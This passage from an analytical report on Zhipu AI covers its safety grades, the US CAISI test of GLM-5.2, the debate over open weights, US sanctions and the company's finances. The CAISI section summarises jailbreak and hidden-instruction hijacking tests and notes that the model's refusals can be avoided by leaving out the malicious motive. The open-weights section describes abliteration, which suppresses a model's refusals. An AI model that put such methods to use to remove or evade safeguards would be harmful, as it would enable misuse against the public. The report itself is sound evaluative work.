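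The red line on self-improvement is harder to reconcile with Zhipu's plans for full self-training, in which a system would rewrite its own code. Tang's September example of an agent speeding up a smaller model seems to stay within the red line, because people chose the task and built the checks. But full self-training is attractive because it would remove the wait for human engineers, and requiring people to approve and assist with every improvement would bring that wait back. Zhipu could perhaps have people approve whole training runs rather than single changes, but neither Zhang nor Tang has said where approval would come in.

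### Outside grades and tests

The Future of Life Institute gave Zhipu a D- in July 2026, with a score of 0.88 on a scale where an A is worth 4. That put it fifth of nine companies, just ahead of Alibaba Cloud at 0.87. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. Seven experts graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators, public documents and the survey, and the institute averaged their grades. Zhipu's previous grade, in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), was a D, with a score of 1.12.

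| Area | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ | F |
| Current harms | D | C- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- |
| Existential safety | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | F |
| Information sharing | C- | D |

Zhipu's score may have fallen because the reviewers became stricter with companies that publish little, rather than because Zhipu became less careful. DeepSeek's score more than halved over the same months, and xAI's fell almost as steeply. The institute also added two indicators to the current-harms section, the only area where Zhipu improved. Several of the low grades reflect missing evidence. On whistleblowing, for instance, some reviewers found little to evaluate at Zhipu, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation.

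The reviewers' written comments are more useful than the letter grade. They found Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers and said it had some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents. They also thought its rating owed more to Chinese regulation than to its own initiative. One reviewer described leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity". Zhipu would presumably cite its internal AGI plan in response, but the reviewers have not read that plan and cannot give it much credit.

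CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tests a model rather than a company's documents. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the US Commerce Department, which put Zhipu on the Entity List. But its findings are mixed, and it called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

CAISI first gave the model 30 requests for help with plainly malicious hacking. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a known flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Its safeguards seem to depend heavily on how malicious a request sounds, so an attacker may only need to leave out the motive. Security researchers also build such attacks to show that a flaw is serious, though, and a model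 that always refused would be less useful to them.

GLM-5.2 was worse at hacking than the best American models. On the full V8 benchmark it scored 21% of the available points, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct, so some of the detail may have been useless.

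The model did best against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, a calendar entry or a document that an agent will read. None of 31 public attacks succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system to develop attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers, but it tested the American models with their makers' extra filters switched on. Zhipu's paying customers may therefore have more protection than these results suggest, though anyone who downloads the model gets roughly what CAISI tested. Zhipu had published no results of its own on the model's safeguards, its resistance to hijacking or its hacking ability. The assessment predates GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4, and GLM-5.3 was much better at long software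 tasks.

### Do open weights make AI safer?

Tang thinks they do. In his July letter, he argued that real security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight rather than technological barriers, as Popa (2026) reports in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*. A month earlier, the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, which showed how quickly users can lose a model that one company controls.

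CAISI's assessment is a good example of the oversight Tang has in mind. The testers did not need Zhipu's permission or an account on its platform, and Zhipu could not have quietly changed the model while they worked. Outside researchers can also study an open model's internals, which closed services rarely allow and interpretability research requires.

The objection is that Zhipu can't recall a model after releasing it. If someone finds a dangerous ability in GLM-5.2, the company can publish a safer version, but the old copies will keep working. Zhipu also can't see what people do with those copies or cut off a user who is planning an attack. Users can also remove the safeguards. One method, abliteration, finds and suppresses the pattern inside a model that leads it to refuse. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Zhang's value function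 has the same weakness, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model with a different reward.

A closed service gives its owner more control, but the owner has to use that control. In September 2026 Zhipu announced an option under which it will not store customers' requests or the model's answers after processing them, according to China Daily's *Zhipu AI ramps up efforts for data privacy* (2026). Banks and software companies have good reasons to want this, but it prevents Zhipu from searching the records of customers who choose the option for signs of misuse. Zhipu can still filter their requests as they arrive.

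The case for releasing a model openly is strong while its dangerous abilities lag behind those of closed models. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability to be similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, so defenders had already had time to look for flaws with a model at least as good. The case weakens as the gap closes, or if defenders cannot patch the danger, as with a biological weapon. At some level of ability, the harm from a release that nobody can reverse will outweigh the benefits of outside scrutiny. Zhipu should say what that level is in a framework, which it still lacks.

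The Beijing statement that Zhang signed supports broad access to the benefits of AI, but it also calls for governments to register the most advanced models and have ways to stop dangerous ones from spreading. In the published accounts, Tang's promise to keep Zhipu's strongest models open to every developer includes no exception for dangerous models. Zhipu may not get to decide alone, because Chinese officials were considering limits on overseas access to the country's best open models, according to a Reuters report that Popa also cites.

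Zhang has defended open weights on scientific and strategic grounds, but in his interviews with the Global Times and Fang he did not discuss what happens if a released model turns out to be dangerous. Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.4 is a little more cautious than the approach in Tang's letter, because a safety assessment comes before wider access. The company has not said what assessment result would lead it to withhold the weights.

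## What did US sanctions change, and what do the listing documents disclose?

Zhipu's Entity List designation took effect on 16 January 2025, eight months after the company signed the Seoul commitments. It restricts what Zhipu can obtain under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of goods, software and technology. Zhipu said this would make no real difference to its business. It repeated the claim to investors before selling shares in Hong Kong a year later, but added a condition that no longer holds because of a new US rule in November 2026.

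### The designation

The notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, lists ten Zhipu companies. One is the parent, then called Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology. The other nine are in Beijing, Hangzhou, Nanjing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, which matches Zhipu's own count of its subsidiaries.

US officials gave one reason for listing all ten, that they "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" through advanced AI research. They named no contract, customer or weapon. The committee that decides these cases has members from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury. It needs "specific and articulable facts" to list a company, but it published none about Zhipu, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the case was.

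A company is harder to remove from the list than to add, because the committee needs only a majority vote to add one but a unanimous vote to remove it. In a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs the list, Under Secretary Alan Estevez called the list a tool for shaping behaviour. The bureau removed three Indian nuclear bodies on the same day. Without published facts, though, it is hard to tell what Zhipu would have to change to be removed too.

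The licence requirement applies to exports from the United States, re-exports from other countries and transfers within China. A Beijing dealer, for example, would need a licence to supply Zhipu with American servers it already had in stock. Officials review applications with a presumption of denial. The requirement covers every item under the EAR, including ordinary network cards as well as advanced chips. Open-source software that anyone can download generally falls outside the EAR. Zhipu can still sell to Americans, and a very small amount of its sales in the first half of 2025 came from the United States.

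The Federal Register entries for Zhipu's companies have no "Footnote 4" designation, which would extend the licence requirement to more foreign-made products that depend on American technology. An early account, Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*, wrongly reported that the company had received one.

### What Zhipu told the public and its investors

Zhipu responded on 15 January, the day before the listing took effect. In a statement that Geopolitechs reprinted in full, the company strongly opposed the listing and said the decision had no factual basis. It promised to go on competing abroad and to keep to "the highest safety standards". Zhipu did not say whether it had worked for the Chinese military, and the statement does not quote Zhang.

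Zhipu said it expected no material effect because it had all the core technology for large models. That reason covers its software, since GLM is Zhipu's own design and no American company can withdraw it. But Zhipu also needs chips to train and run its models, and its statement did not mention them.

MLex, a regulatory news service, expected the sanctions to damage business confidence and international cooperation instead. Zhipu's early foreign sales do not support this. Its revenue from installing models for customers in Malaysia and Singapore rose from 1.1 million yuan in all of 2024 to 17.9 million in the first half of 2025. These sums are small, and some customers may have decided to buy before the sanctions, but not all of them left. The effect on research partnerships is harder to measure.

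Before the share sale, Zhipu gave investors a different argument, and this one did cover hardware:

1. The Entity List restricts Zhipu's access to items under the EAR.
2. Zhipu did not rely on any such item from the start of 2022 to June 2025.
3. The listing has therefore had no material adverse effect on the business.
4. It will have none in the near future either, assuming that the United States does not expand the EAR restrictions or list more entities.

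Zhipu added that its sanctions lawyers had also found no material effect. But Zhipu's argument depends on its claim that it relied on no EAR item during the period in question, which is surprising. That period includes May to July 2022, when, according to the 2022 paper on GLM-130B, the model's developers trained it on 96 servers, each with eight A100 chips from the American company Nvidia.

The two accounts can both be true if Zhipu used American chips owned by someone else. US export rules have mostly controlled where chips go, and much less who uses them over a network. A company that rents computing time could therefore say it had obtained no restricted items, even if all its computing ran on Nvidia chips. Alternatively, "rely" may mean only that Zhipu could have managed with other chips. The company did not explain the word in the summary it gave investors.

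Its accounts make the first reading plausible. Knowledge Atlas Technology reported that capital expenditure fell by 84% in 2025, to 74.7 million yuan, because the company had switched from mainly leasing equipment to buying most of its computing power as a service. It attributed the switch to rapid growth and the need for flexibility, which is a reasonable explanation, but the switch also left Zhipu more dependent on other companies' access to chips.

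### The rule on rented chips

Chinese developers had been able to use Nvidia chips without importing them, through data centres outside China. A US rule targeting this kind of arrangement took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's account that month.

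The rule expands the EAR restrictions, so Zhipu's fourth step no longer applies. The company's directors had offered no assurance for this case, and investors can't use their earlier assurance to judge the new rule. The expansion does not prove that the company has suffered.

The rule should have little effect on Zhipu if the company used no American chips, even through a rented service. Unnamed insiders cited by Cornelißen, however, linked the rule to a delay of GLM-5.5, which implies a substantial effect. A developer may prefer to blame a late model on an outside cause, but the insiders' explanation only makes sense if Zhipu was using foreign data centres for GLM-5.5 or counting on them.

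Zhang had given a very different account in his Changsha speech ten days before the rule took effect, saying that Zhipu trained its models and ran them for users entirely on Chinese hardware. This cannot be true of every GLM model, since GLM-130B was trained on Nvidia chips. It could be true of the models Zhipu was developing or selling in November 2026.

The evidence is better for serving models than for training them. In its 2025 results, the company said its engineers had rewritten low-level code for GLM-5 so that Chinese chips could run it about as efficiently as the best foreign ones. Tang's September 2026 post was also about serving a model, a smaller version of GLM-5.3. Training a large model is a harder test because thousands of chips have to exchange results for weeks, and a fault in a few can hold up the rest.

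Zhang and the insiders could both be right. Zhipu may have moved its existing models to Chinese chips and still have needed foreign ones for the much larger GLM-5.5. In that case, Zhang's statement was accurate when he made it but did not hold for the next model. If GLM-5.5 was also training only on Chinese chips, the new rule would be a weak excuse for a delay.

### A shortage with several causes

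In its report to shareholders, Zhipu attributed its lack of computing power in early 2026 to the sudden popularity of OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. Zhipu's own subscription for such agents, launched in March, attracted 400,000 customers in 20 days. Demand growing that quickly would strain any supplier, so the shortage is not clear evidence about the effect of sanctions.

Sanctions limit what Zhipu can do about a shortage, but the Entity List is only part of the reason. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to all of China. The Entity List mainly cut Zhipu off from the weaker chips that other Chinese companies could still buy. Its effect is therefore best judged by comparing Zhipu with an unlisted Chinese rival, which also had to do without Nvidia's best chips. The gap in chip access between those two is smaller than the gap between Zhipu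 and an American lab.

Zhipu's 2025 accounts show no obvious damage from the sanctions. Cloud revenue, from models that customers use over the internet, almost quadrupled to 190.4 million yuan. Higher computing costs should hurt the cloud business first, but its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service) rose from 3.3% to 18.9%. Zhipu credited more efficient software, larger scale and higher prices. These results support the claim that the sanctions had no material effect in their first year, but they can't show how much faster Zhipu would have grown with more chips, and the shortage came after the year ended.

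### The Hong Kong listing and its American buyers

Being on the US Entity List did not keep investors away from Zhipu, which began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. It sold 37,419,500 shares at HK$116.20 and raised about HK$4.35 billion, according to its lawyers at Linklaters (2026). Baker McKenzie (2026), which advised the banks, valued the whole company at about HK$51 billion. That was more than double its late 2024 valuation of over 20 billion yuan, reported by Zhang Yushuo (2025) of Yicai in *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*.

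In February the banks used an option to take more shares at the same price, which brought the total to HK$5.0 billion. (The company later gave the number of extra shares as 5,623,900, but its share count and the money raised both fit 5,612,900.)

According to the broker uSMART, Zhipu expected original proceeds of HK$4.17 billion after costs and planned to spend 70% of that, or HK$2.92 billion, on research into general AI models. It planned to split the rest equally among its model platform, partnerships and investments, and everyday needs.

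A second US restriction did affect the sale. In its application, Knowledge Atlas Technology warned that nobody could offer or sell the shares to Americans, citing a US investment rule that took effect in January 2025. The rule limits American investment in certain Chinese technology companies, including AI developers. It is separate from the Entity List, so the company's assurance about the EAR did not cover it. Zhipu sold all the shares on offer without American money, but it may have got a lower price because there were fewer possible buyers.

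When Zhipu sold more shares in July 2026, it allowed large American institutions to take part. The investment rule makes an exception for publicly traded securities, which probably explains the change.

### Who controls the company

In April 2023, five people, including Zhang Peng, and three partnerships agreed to vote their shares together for as long as any of them holds shares. Before the listing, they owned 33.03% of Zhipu. The listing papers refer to the five people by title and surname, such as "Dr. Zhang". Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026), the announcement of the July share sale, gives their full names as Zhang Peng, Liu Debing, Tang Jie, Li Juanzi and Xu Bin.

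By July 2026 the group's share had fallen to 29.84%, only because the company had issued new shares. The group still held about 133 million shares, the same as before the listing. Hong Kong treats anyone with at least 30% of the votes as a controlling shareholder. The shares issued in February took the group just below 30%, so the company now calls it the "Single Largest Group of Shareholders". The group remains very powerful because its members always vote together and many small shareholders never vote.

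Hong Kong law treats each member of the group as having an interest in all the shares that the others hold, so the 29.84% applies to Zhang as much as to Tang or Liu. The July announcement gives only the group's total, not the number of shares Zhang himself owns.

The December 2025 application named nine current and proposed directors. Zhang was one of three executive directors, and Li Juanzi had a non-executive seat. Tang was not on the list, so he had no formal vote on the board. His formal power over the company comes from the shareholders' agreement, which also binds Zhang.

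### Larger losses, but less per yuan earned

Zhipu's revenue and losses have both grown quickly. Amounts in this table are in millions of yuan, except in the last column.

| Year | Revenue | Research and development | Loss | Loss per yuan of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 57.4 | 84.4 | 143.7 | 2.5 |
| 2023 | 124.5 | 528.9 | 788.0 | 6.3 |
| 2024 | 312.4 | 2,195.4 | 2,958.0 | 9.5 |
| 2025 | 724.3 | 3,180.4 | 4,718.2 | 6.5 |

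The last column is the loss divided by revenue. It fell from 9.5 in 2024 to 6.5 in 2025 because revenue grew proportionally faster than the loss. But the loss still grew by 1,760 million yuan while revenue grew by only 412 million, which is about 4.3 yuan of extra loss for each extra yuan of sales. Zhipu therefore got no closer to breaking even that year.

The 2025 loss includes 937 million yuan that the company did not spend. Early investors had the right to ask for their money back, so accountants treated their stakes as a debt, and the growth of that debt was counted as a loss. Without this item, the loss per yuan of revenue fell from 8.0 to 5.2. The company prefers an adjusted figure that also leaves out the cost of paying staff in shares, which lowers the 2025 figure to 4.4. This makes the loss look smaller than it should, because giving shares to staff reduces other shareholders' stakes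 in the company.

The same debt made Zhipu look insolvent. At the end of 2025 its liabilities exceeded its assets by 8.1 billion yuan, but 10.1 billion yuan of those liabilities were the investors' stakes, which became ordinary shares on the day of the listing. On the year-end figures, that change alone would have left Zhipu with about 2 billion yuan more in assets than in liabilities, before counting the money from new shareholders.

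Zhipu lost about 2.36 billion yuan in each half of 2025, but its revenue rose from 191 million yuan in the first half to 533 million in the second. Part of the rise is seasonal, since revenue was also higher in the second half of 2024. Zhipu lost 4.4 yuan per yuan of revenue in the second half of 2025, down from 6.4 in the same period of 2024.

### Raising more money

By 30 June 2026, less than six months after the listing, Zhipu had used HK$4.59 billion of the HK$4.90 billion it raised after costs. At that rate, the remainder would have lasted about twelve days. Zhipu had begun the year with other cash and 5.2 billion yuan in unused bank credit, so it was not about to run out of money. But it was spending its capital much faster than its revenue could replace it.

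On 9 July Zhipu agreed to sell up to 19.78 million new shares at HK$1,588 each, nearly fourteen times the price in its January Hong Kong listing. If investors bought them all, the sale would raise HK$31.4 billion, more than six times as much as the listing, from less than half as many shares. The price was at the bottom of the range given in The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* (2026) and 13% below the previous day's close, so buyers had some bargaining power. The sale was due to close on 13 July.

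Zhipu expected to use all of this money by the end of 2027. After costs, it would come to about 28 billion yuan, nearly nine times the company's 2025 spending on research and development. Zhipu planned to spend it on several things, including buying or leasing cloud computing, acquisitions and working capital. Four months later the United States restricted one source of cloud computing, so part of the money may now have to go to Chinese suppliers, whether or not they offer the best value.

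Zhipu also wants to list in mainland China. Lee reports in *Listed less than half a year, Knowledge Atlas seeks A-share return* that five months after its Hong Kong debut, the company announced a plan to raise up to 15 billion yuan on Shanghai's STAR Market, an exchange for technology companies. Zhipu, which is listed as Knowledge Atlas Technology, put the plan to its shareholders in June 2026, along with a proposal to change its English name to Z.AI Co., Ltd. A Shanghai listing would give it access to a large group of mainland investors, whom the American investment rule does not affect.
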